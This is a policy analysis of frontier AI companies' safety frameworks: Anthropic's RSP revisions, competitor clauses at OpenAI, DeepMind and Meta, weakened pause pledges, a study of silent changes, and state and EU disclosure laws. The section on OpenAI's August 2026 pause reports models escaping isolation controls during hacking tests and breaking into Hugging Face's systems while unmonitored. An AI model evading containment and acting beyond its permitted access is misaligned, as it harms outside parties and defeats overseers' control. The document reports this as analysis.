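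The other new document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated aims that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". They include finding unusual ways to protect models from the best-resourced attackers, and keeping central records of all critical development work. Anthropic may change the goals, though it says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier just because it can't achieve them. Anthropic says it had met two of the goals by 2 April 2026, by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the launch goal, which was an easy one to meet, with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

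### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It also argued that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

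The second reason was that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. The third was that one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that its top security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

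Ambiguous tests are a good reason to doubt that thresholds will do much to persuade others. They are a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because the old policy already had a rule for doubtful cases, which Anthropic followed in May 2025. The doubt mattered more at higher levels, where a precautionary upgrade might be extremely expensive.

The RAND example is also less decisive than it seems. For the most advanced research models, version 2.2 required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's level 4. Anthropic had added that it might need something higher, so level 5 was possible but not yet required. A company could also struggle to reach level 4 alone, but the quotation does not show that.

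The argument about collective action is the strongest, although the old policy already addressed the problem. Since October 2024 it had included an exception clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a dangerous rival did not match them. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic overlooked this clause and described its previous commitment as one it had made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which makes the old promise seem stricter than it was.

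### Why the exception stayed unused

Anthropic did not cite the exception or claim that its conditions had been met. It described a world in which one developer pauses while the others continue, and wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The exception covered a slightly different situation. It required a rival to be at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, whether or not anyone had paused, and Anthropic named no such rival.

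It relied instead on the general rule for policy changes, under which the board approves amendments after consulting the Trust. The rule did not limit what the board could change or require any particular reason for a change.

To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to judge that a rival was endangering the world, and the promise would have stayed in the policy for other cases. Anthropic instead amended the policy, which required no finding about anyone and removed the promise for every case. The policy's sentence on changes turned out to matter more than the footnote about rivals attached to it. An outsider studying that footnote in 2025 might have concluded that only a reckless competitor could undo the promise.

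Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's decision to drop the promise. They argue that if Anthropic had kept it, the company would eventually have had to either pause and fall behind or rely on the exception. Relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly and offered other measures in return. But Anthropic faces the same temptation under version 3.0, because it can still justify going ahead by comparing itself with its rivals. The main improvement is that the board and the Trust have to agree.

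On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling out that ability was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under version 2.2, a model that crossed this threshold would have needed ASL-3 security and a detailed case that Anthropic had reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic already had the security and had just published a report on sabotage risks that addressed similar issues, so this threshold alone would probably not have forced a pause. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, might have, because it required security against states. Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and made security against states a recommendation. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

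### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

In version 3.1, from 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer in cases outside the three scenarios. Anthropic was already free to do this, as it acknowledged, since no company needs its own policy's permission to stop work. The sentence may reassure employees who want to propose a pause, but "strongly consider" does not commit Anthropic to one.

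Version 3.2, from 29 April, strengthened the Trust's oversight. It let the Trust require Anthropic to carry out an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report. It also gave the Trust the right to receive regular briefings and to approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it about them. The Trust can use these powers without waiting for a model to become highly capable. But the board still only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so the board could remove these powers. The Trust's best protection against that is probably its power to appoint some of the directors.

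Version 3.3, from 26 May, made the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model has to be able to replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world, but the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

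In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic tightened some disclosure rules and loosened another. It must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report and aim to give a brief reason for each. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must receive it, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed this change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change matters somewhat because the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version omits too much.

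The most important changes in this period may be to the definition of a "highly capable" model. Only such models can trigger the duty to delay in the first two scenarios, and a model qualifies by crossing the threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold was crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress was twice as fast as would be expected without AI's help, plausibly because of automation.

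Version 3.4 made the second test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly to the research. Suppose a shortage of computing power sharply slows human-led progress, and AI systems make up the difference, so the overall pace stays the same. This could have counted as crossing the threshold under version 3.1, but it does not under version 3.4. Anthropic explained that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might just continue. This reason is coherent, but a model could be doing most of the AI research in that case, and Anthropic would not have to delay because of it unless the model could also replace the entire research staff.

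### One model under three versions

Suppose Anthropic is training a new model and finds that it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, but the company's defences against theft and misuse are not yet good enough. All three versions below treat this ability as a reason for stronger safeguards, but they differ on what happens when the safeguards are missing.

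| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Pause until the containment measures are in place | Pause training of any model that is as capable or more so, until ASL-3 security is in place | No stated duty to pause |
| The existing weights | Store them only with ASL-3 containment | Protect them with equally good interim measures, or delete them | Keep them under ASL-3 protections; no stated consequence if these are missing |
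| Release | Delay until the deployment measures are in place and expert testing finds no risk of catastrophe | Use equally good interim measures, or withdraw the model and offer a weaker one | Apply ASL-3 protections; executives decide whether to release |
| A rival with weaker safeguards | Irrelevant, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower the required safeguards | Anthropic may weigh this; the board and Trust must approve if it plays a major role |

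Under version 1.0, Anthropic simply had to stop if a required safeguard was missing. Version 2.2 gave it more ways to continue, but each had to provide "the same level of assurance" as the missing safeguard. Anthropic could, for example, keep the weights on an isolated network while it finished its permanent defences. Only the security standard had to be in place for training to resume, because a model doesn't need customer filters while nobody outside the company can use it. Version 2.2 was harsher than a pause in one respect, because if no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would have to delete a model that might have cost a great deal to train.

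Under version 3.4, Anthropic would break a promise if it lacked these defences, because it has pledged to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 left unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet its unilateral commitments, and later versions do not settle this. Anthropic would have to report a noteworthy lapse, generally in its next Risk Report, and explain why it thought the benefits justified the remaining risk. This example is now unlikely, since the company has had these protections since May 2025.

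The difference is greater for a model that dramatically accelerates AI research. Suppose Anthropic has one, cannot protect it from theft by a state, and has a careless competitor two months behind. Version 1.0 had no threshold specifically for this ability, although the model would probably have reached ASL-3 or higher on other grounds. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not train or deploy such a model until it had described the necessary safeguards, which had to include security against states. To go ahead without that security, it would have had to invoke the exception or amend the policy.

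Under version 3.4, Anthropic could continue. It would have to make progress on its roadmap and produce a Risk Report, which outsiders would review. The board and the Trust would also have to approve if the competitor's carelessness was a major part of its argument. If the competitor were two years behind instead of two months, Anthropic would probably count as having a significant lead, and it would have to delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained.

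## Safety rules that depend on what competitors do

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have let other developers' behaviour affect their safety rules, much as Anthropic did with its exception for dangerous rivals. OpenAI has set the most detailed conditions, and there is no public sign that it has lowered a safeguard under them. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned training run without waiting for a rival to do the same, so a company with a competitor clause can still slow down alone.

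### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had no clause about competitors and barred the company from releasing a model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The second version replaced it in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

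The framework's clause is broader than that summary. A rival only has to "develop or release" such a system, so OpenAI could respond to a model that nobody outside the rival company can use. But OpenAI may lower its safeguards only in the area where the rival was careless, so it could not weaken its protection against hacking because another company had poor biological safeguards.

OpenAI must also meet five conditions.

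| Condition | What it guards against | Who can tell whether OpenAI has met it |
|---|---|---|
| "Rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this | Acting on a rumour | OpenAI, unless it publishes the evidence |
| Assess that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | Adding a serious new danger | OpenAI |
| Publicly acknowledge the change | A secret reduction | Anyone |
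| Keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's | Sinking to the rival's level | OpenAI, and perhaps the rival |
| Share information to support that comparison | An empty claim to be safer | Whoever receives the information, which the framework leaves open |

OpenAI judges the two hardest questions itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision, but no outsider has to approve it.

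The condition about overall risk covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could therefore accept a higher risk of smaller disasters and still meet the condition.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it hasn't invoked the competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it routinely considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards. This test sets no minimum for safeguards, so if a careless release elsewhere raised the baseline, the group could decide that weaker ones were sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered a requirement. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary, so a careful reader might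 notice the change. Even so, the lack of any announcement under the competitor clause is only weak evidence that rivals have had no influence.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has no competitor clause. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's and the European Union's rules, and designates it as the framework that California's law requires. OpenAI says in it that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. Invoking the competitor clause elsewhere would not change that rule. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it lists "insights from other deployed models" among the evidence it may use.

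### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer and covers more. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, saying they do much less for society if only some developers adopt them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

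Google DeepMind's wording describes the problem reasonably well, but it is hard to say what the company has promised. OpenAI's clause applies only if a particular rival does a particular thing, while Google DeepMind's could apply if the field as a whole is slow to act, which has arguably been true since the company published it. Google DeepMind's wording also doesn't include OpenAI's promises to give public notice and to maintain better protection than the rival.

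Google DeepMind (2025) has since described a September update that made its critical capability levels more precise. These are the thresholds at which it expects to need stronger safeguards. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, the tracked capability level. More precise thresholds make it easier to tell when a safeguard is due, but they don't help much if the company can still decline to adopt it because others have not.

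Meta built a comparison with other tools into its threshold for stopping development. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, it promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it could not reduce the risk. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta could argue that its own model was not unique and that the duty to stop did not apply. It could then continue without lowering a safeguard or announcing an exception.

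OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it chose which dangers to track, but it used a different baseline. It tracks dangers that are "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm without frontier AI, using, for example, only the tools available in 2021. A fixed date like this is a simple way to stop a threshold from rising each time any company releases a more dangerous model.

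Meta published a fuller framework in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, credits Meta for explaining in more detail how it identifies threats and for including provisions on losing control of a model. It also recommends that Meta make its thresholds measurable. Until Meta does, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, whatever rules Meta sets about rivals.

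### Two companies and one defection

The main argument for a competitor clause is that if a careful company pauses alone, a less careful one can take the lead. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, but A has much better safeguards. A finds a danger that it can't yet control and pauses for a year. B carries on, wins many of A's customers and ends the year with the most capable model in the world, but its safeguards are no better than before. Anthropic gave much the same argument for dropping its promise to pause.

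A's pause may still have done some good. There is one dangerous model instead of two, and B can no longer copy A's latest methods or tell its investors that it has to keep up with A. How much this matters depends on how heavily B relied on A's progress, which neither company is likely to know.

Now suppose neither company pauses, but each has promised to keep its safeguards at 90 unless the other's fall lower, in which case it may match them. B breaks its promise by cutting its safeguards to 50 to release a product sooner. A may then drop to 50 without breaking its own promise, so B's one breach releases both companies from the commitment to stay at 90.

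A defender of the clause could say that it deters B. If B knows that A will match any cut, B gains little by cutting first. That argument holds in some price wars, but is less convincing here because the public bears most of the harm from weak safeguards. B may also want A to drop to 50, since nobody could then point to A as proof that a company can do better.

Under OpenAI's conditions, A would have to stay more protective than B, so it could fall to 51 but no further. B couldn't then use A's conduct to justify another cut, because A would still be the safer of the two. This limit would stop the companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, although A would already have given up most of its lead in safety.

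The floor is less useful once a third company appears. If company C releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 20, company A could cite C and drop its own safeguards to 21. The framework compares OpenAI with "the other AI developer", so the least careful company with a dangerous enough model sets the floor. A fixed minimum, such as 70 regardless of what others do, would prevent this, but OpenAI has not set one.

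The requirement to confirm what a rival has done matters because companies know little about each other. Suppose B's safeguards score 80, but A mistakes them for 50 and drops to 55. If B has the same clause, it can truthfully say that A is less protective and drop to 56. One honest mistake has left both companies far below where they began. Public notice gives B a chance to correct the mistake, but only if A gives that notice early enough. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment but does not promise to announce it in advance.

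The condition about overall risk could be the strictest of the five, since it might forbid A's cut altogether. How strict it is depends largely on what A compares its cut with. If criminals can already get everything they want from B's model, weaker safeguards at A add little risk. Five companies could each reason this way and each add too little risk to count as meaningful, yet the total could be large. The condition would work better if a company had to consider what would happen if every developer in its position did the same.

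The same reasoning makes it hard for any company to stop first. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each of these positions depends on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. In the example, A and B would both keep going while saying they were willing to pause.

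A joint agreement that outsiders could verify would solve more of this problem than better wording in one company's framework. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures that change companies' incentives. It promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon".

### The July 2026 finding on pause pledges

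Promises to halt development were once a normal part of AI companies' safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists them among the features the companies' policies share. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", with some citing conditions that depend on competitors.

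The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas, each choosing how much weight to give them. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Reviewers called the changes to the pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and argued that they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

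Neither the institute nor the panel is neutral. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several panel members share its concerns. The panel included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about advanced AI for years. A panel with a different outlook might well have given higher grades, or seen some of the changes as corrections to rules that were too rigid.

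Such leanings matter less for the claim that the pledges changed, because anyone can check that against the texts. Anthropic's clearly did, since it removed its rule on pausing training in February 2026. OpenAI's case is less clear-cut, and it is fair to say that its pledge was weakened but not voided. OpenAI added a way to lower its safeguards, but its framework still requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

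Russell went further in a comment that accompanied the report. The Future of Life Institute quoted him as saying that companies had backed away from releasing systems only with appropriate safety measures and were now "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's written conditions don't support that description, since they rule out a change that meaningfully increases the risk of severe harm. His remark is closer to a prediction of how companies will apply such conditions under pressure.

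### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The institute finished collecting evidence about two months before the clearest test so far of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but only one of its two reasons came from the framework.

The other was a security breach. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed the pause, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported it the same day.

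No OpenAI model had a Critical rating at the time of the breach, so the framework's rule on halting development did not require this pause. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved in the breach because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. A rule that takes effect at a threshold can't help much when the company underestimates how dangerous a model is.

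OpenAI applied the framework on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also attributed the slowdown to the possible Critical rating.

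By 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and "a significant number" of Astra workloads had yet to meet the new standards. The new monitoring used roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The hold therefore began after OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, or possibly earlier, and ended before the company announced the rating.

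It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its framework to the letter. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls throughout August. OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the specified safeguards, and that work meeting them could continue. But the framework has no published standard for Critical models that anyone could use to check this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, had already noted that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

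OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but it rated Astra Critical under the existing version. This was hardly a breach, since OpenAI had not made a firm promise. However, it had to set its safety requirements while it was training the model they applied to. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

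The pause was still a real restraint, because OpenAI delayed a major model and its largest planned run while its closest rival was not stopping. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI's 18 August announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if models' abilities outstripped safety work.

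OpenAI's competitor clause would have been hard to invoke anyway, because it requires a rival without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic had published extensive ones. The pause was also short, and OpenAI had a recent, embarrassing breach to explain, which gave it a strong reason to slow down whatever its framework required. A company that accepts a few weeks' delay after such a breach might not accept a year's delay because of a test result, especially if a careless rival were about to overtake it, and OpenAI has not yet had to make that choice.

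## Rules for making and announcing changes

A company can drop a safety pledge without using an exception clause by amending the document that contains it, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. The rules for amending safety frameworks rarely prevent this, and most only require the company to tell people about a change. By Zhu's count, companies' own accounts of their revisions clearly identify only about a third of the material changes. California and the European Union now require companies to explain their revisions, but a company can satisfy either set of rules without listing every promise it has changed.

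### What a company must do to change a pledge

Some revision clauses require nothing at all of the company. Others require notice, reasons, a list of edits or another body's approval.

| What the company must do | Example | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Microsoft may update its code of conduct for AI services "from time to time" | Whether anyone outside will notice |
| Give notice | Anthropic emails customers when it updates its usage policy | Which rules changed, and why |
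| Give reasons | Altman promises openness about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change | Whether the reasons cover every change |
| List the edits | Anthropic promises to log all changes to its RSP | Whether the list is complete |
| Get approval | Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | What would justify a refusal |

Only the last of these can stop a change. Anthropic's rule is stricter than OpenAI's. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them. Anthropic's stricter rule still did not prevent the company from dropping its pause commitment.

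Giving notice, stating reasons and listing changes affect only what outsiders learn. A notice alerts them to the new text, and the reasons explain the company's thinking. Someone who relies on one promise needs the list, because a framework typically contains dozens of commitments and a general explanation may not mention the one they rely on.

A rule about revisions is itself a pledge, so a company can weaken it too. Microsoft used to promise an "explicit discussion" every six months of how its safety framework might need to improve. The framework's February 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve months.

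### How Zhu counted silent changes

In September 2026 Zhu published the first systematic measurement of how fully companies disclose changes to their safety frameworks. The study covers the frameworks of twelve developers and every changelog, redline and announcement they published to explain a revision. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 commitments, counting anything the company said it would do, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

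To code the changes, Zhu matched each commitment in the earlier version with its counterpart in the later one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another, and as an addition if it appeared only in the later version.

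For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

A company can weaken a pledge and still announce the change clearly. Meta's 2026 changelog, for example, shows that the rule for models at its "high" risk threshold went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which is a serious weakening.

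A change was partly announced if the account named the commitment or its general subject without saying what had happened to it. Microsoft's changelog described the move from six months to twelve as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would know that the timing had changed, but not that Microsoft had halved the minimum frequency.

A change counts as silent if the company's account of its changes did not identify it, even in general terms. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The second version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers this change.

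Zhu calculated the silent revision rate in two ways, because partly announced changes could reasonably count either way:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's revision contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and made 10 silently. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is 24 ÷ 42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

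### What the study found

Companies published explanations for eight of the twelve revisions. xAI made the other four and explained none of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first to second | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
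| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, first to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

A long explanation could still leave changes out. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its RSP was more than 14,000 words long, yet on the strict reading it left out two-thirds of the changes. For instance, it didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, while the number of words mattered less. Eight revisions are too few to be sure of either pattern.

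Redlines disclosed changes more fully because they show every edit. Anthropic has published them for five revisions of the RSP, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision since 2024. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1, an update Anthropic had described as two minor clarifications and some "smaller edits for style and clarity". Zhu found five material changes, four that each weakened a commitment and one that added a commitment. The redline marked all five, but the two written summaries did not fully account for the changes to how Anthropic uses staff feedback on its Risk Reports and to which internal models a report must cover.

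A redline marks punctuation fixes and deleted promises with equal prominence, so readers still have to work out which edits matter.

Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of the twelve revisions. Zhu found that weakenings made up three-quarters of the changes overall, but that figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With these included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. However, this count gives every commitment equal weight, and adding two promises about paperwork does not make up for dropping a promise not to release dangerous models.

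Companies were also less clear about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but when they weakened a promise, they were more likely to name the subject without saying whether the promise had become weaker or stronger.

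Zhu suggests that changelog writers may simply be keener on their new measures. Whatever the reason, someone who relies on a changelog will get too favourable an impression of the revision.

### How far to trust the numbers

A Claude model did the first pass of the coding. Zhu, the only human coder, then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Other runs of the same model and two different Claude models later repeated some or all of the work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, although its results do not stand out as unusually good.

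The models agreed well on whether a change was material and which direction it went, but less well on whether the company had announced it. On that last question, in a sample of fifty entries, the two other models' agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They mostly disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate.

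The lenient rate depended heavily on how Zhu handled doubtful cases. It fell from 53% to 30% after a re-examination of disputed entries, mostly because many changes moved from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The conclusion that companies often fail to describe changes clearly is therefore safer than any exact figure for the share of changes they leave out completely.

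Some of Zhu's coding decisions are debatable. Zhu treats Anthropic's original pause commitment as silently weakened in version 2.0, where it became a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". But Anthropic also promised elsewhere in version 2.0 to pause training until a security standard was in place, so another coder might have matched the original commitment to that passage. Zhu also counts the removal of Anthropic's promise to delete unsafe model weights as announced. A stricter coder would have disagreed, because in its announcement Anthropic spoke only of making its unilateral commitments "more realistic".

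The study also has no comparison group. Nobody has measured how fully banks or drug companies describe changes to similar documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and unannounced edits

Stelling and colleagues had noticed the problem a year earlier. They mainly graded frameworks as they stood, but they also compared versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without clear justification. Zhu checked several of their examples against the original documents and used them to set the coding rules.

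In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind removed the number and dates from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though it announced that it had sharpened its capability levels. Previously, a model reached the threshold if progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates". In the same revision, the company replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider how a model compares with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

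Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, was better. Most of its material changes to existing commitments strengthened them, and it has the lowest strict rate in the study. But the company clearly announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened commitments and none of the six that weakened them.

xAI has been less open about its revisions. After publishing its finished framework in August 2025, it issued new versions on 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026, and Zhu found no changelog or other account of either. The December revision was small and mostly added commitments or strengthened them. The June revision made 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened a commitment.

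The most visible commitment xAI dropped in June was a numerical limit on dishonesty. It had promised to deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In the new version, xAI says it will judge whether each risk is "acceptable", with a margin of security. The old limit was very generous, so dropping it may not have made xAI's models any less honest. But outsiders can no longer run the test and compare the result with a promised limit.

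Companies also edit documents without giving them a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label or at the same web address. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its framework without changing the version number. The framework had covered models that matched or exceeded the current frontier, and after the edit it covered only those that exceeded it.

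The Midas Project, which noticed in 2025 that Anthropic had removed a reference to its White House commitments, runs a tracker called AI Policy Watchtower that logs changes to companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. The tracker can alert people soon after an edit, when a complaint may still have some effect, but unlike Zhu's study, it does not measure what share of changes each company discloses.

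### Legal duties to explain a revision

Governments have started to require AI companies to explain their changes. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies in full to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

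DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define "material modification". The law also does not require the company to publish its explanation before the change takes effect. A developer could presumably weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. It is unclear whether the old or the new version would bind the company in the meantime.

AI developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. Signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

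New York's RAISE Act copies California's 30-day rule almost word for word. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

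| | California | EU Code of Practice | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must accompany a change | A justification | A changelog stating how and why | A justification |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | 30 days |
| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office | The public |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
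| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | August 2026 for new models, 2027 for existing ones | January 2027 |

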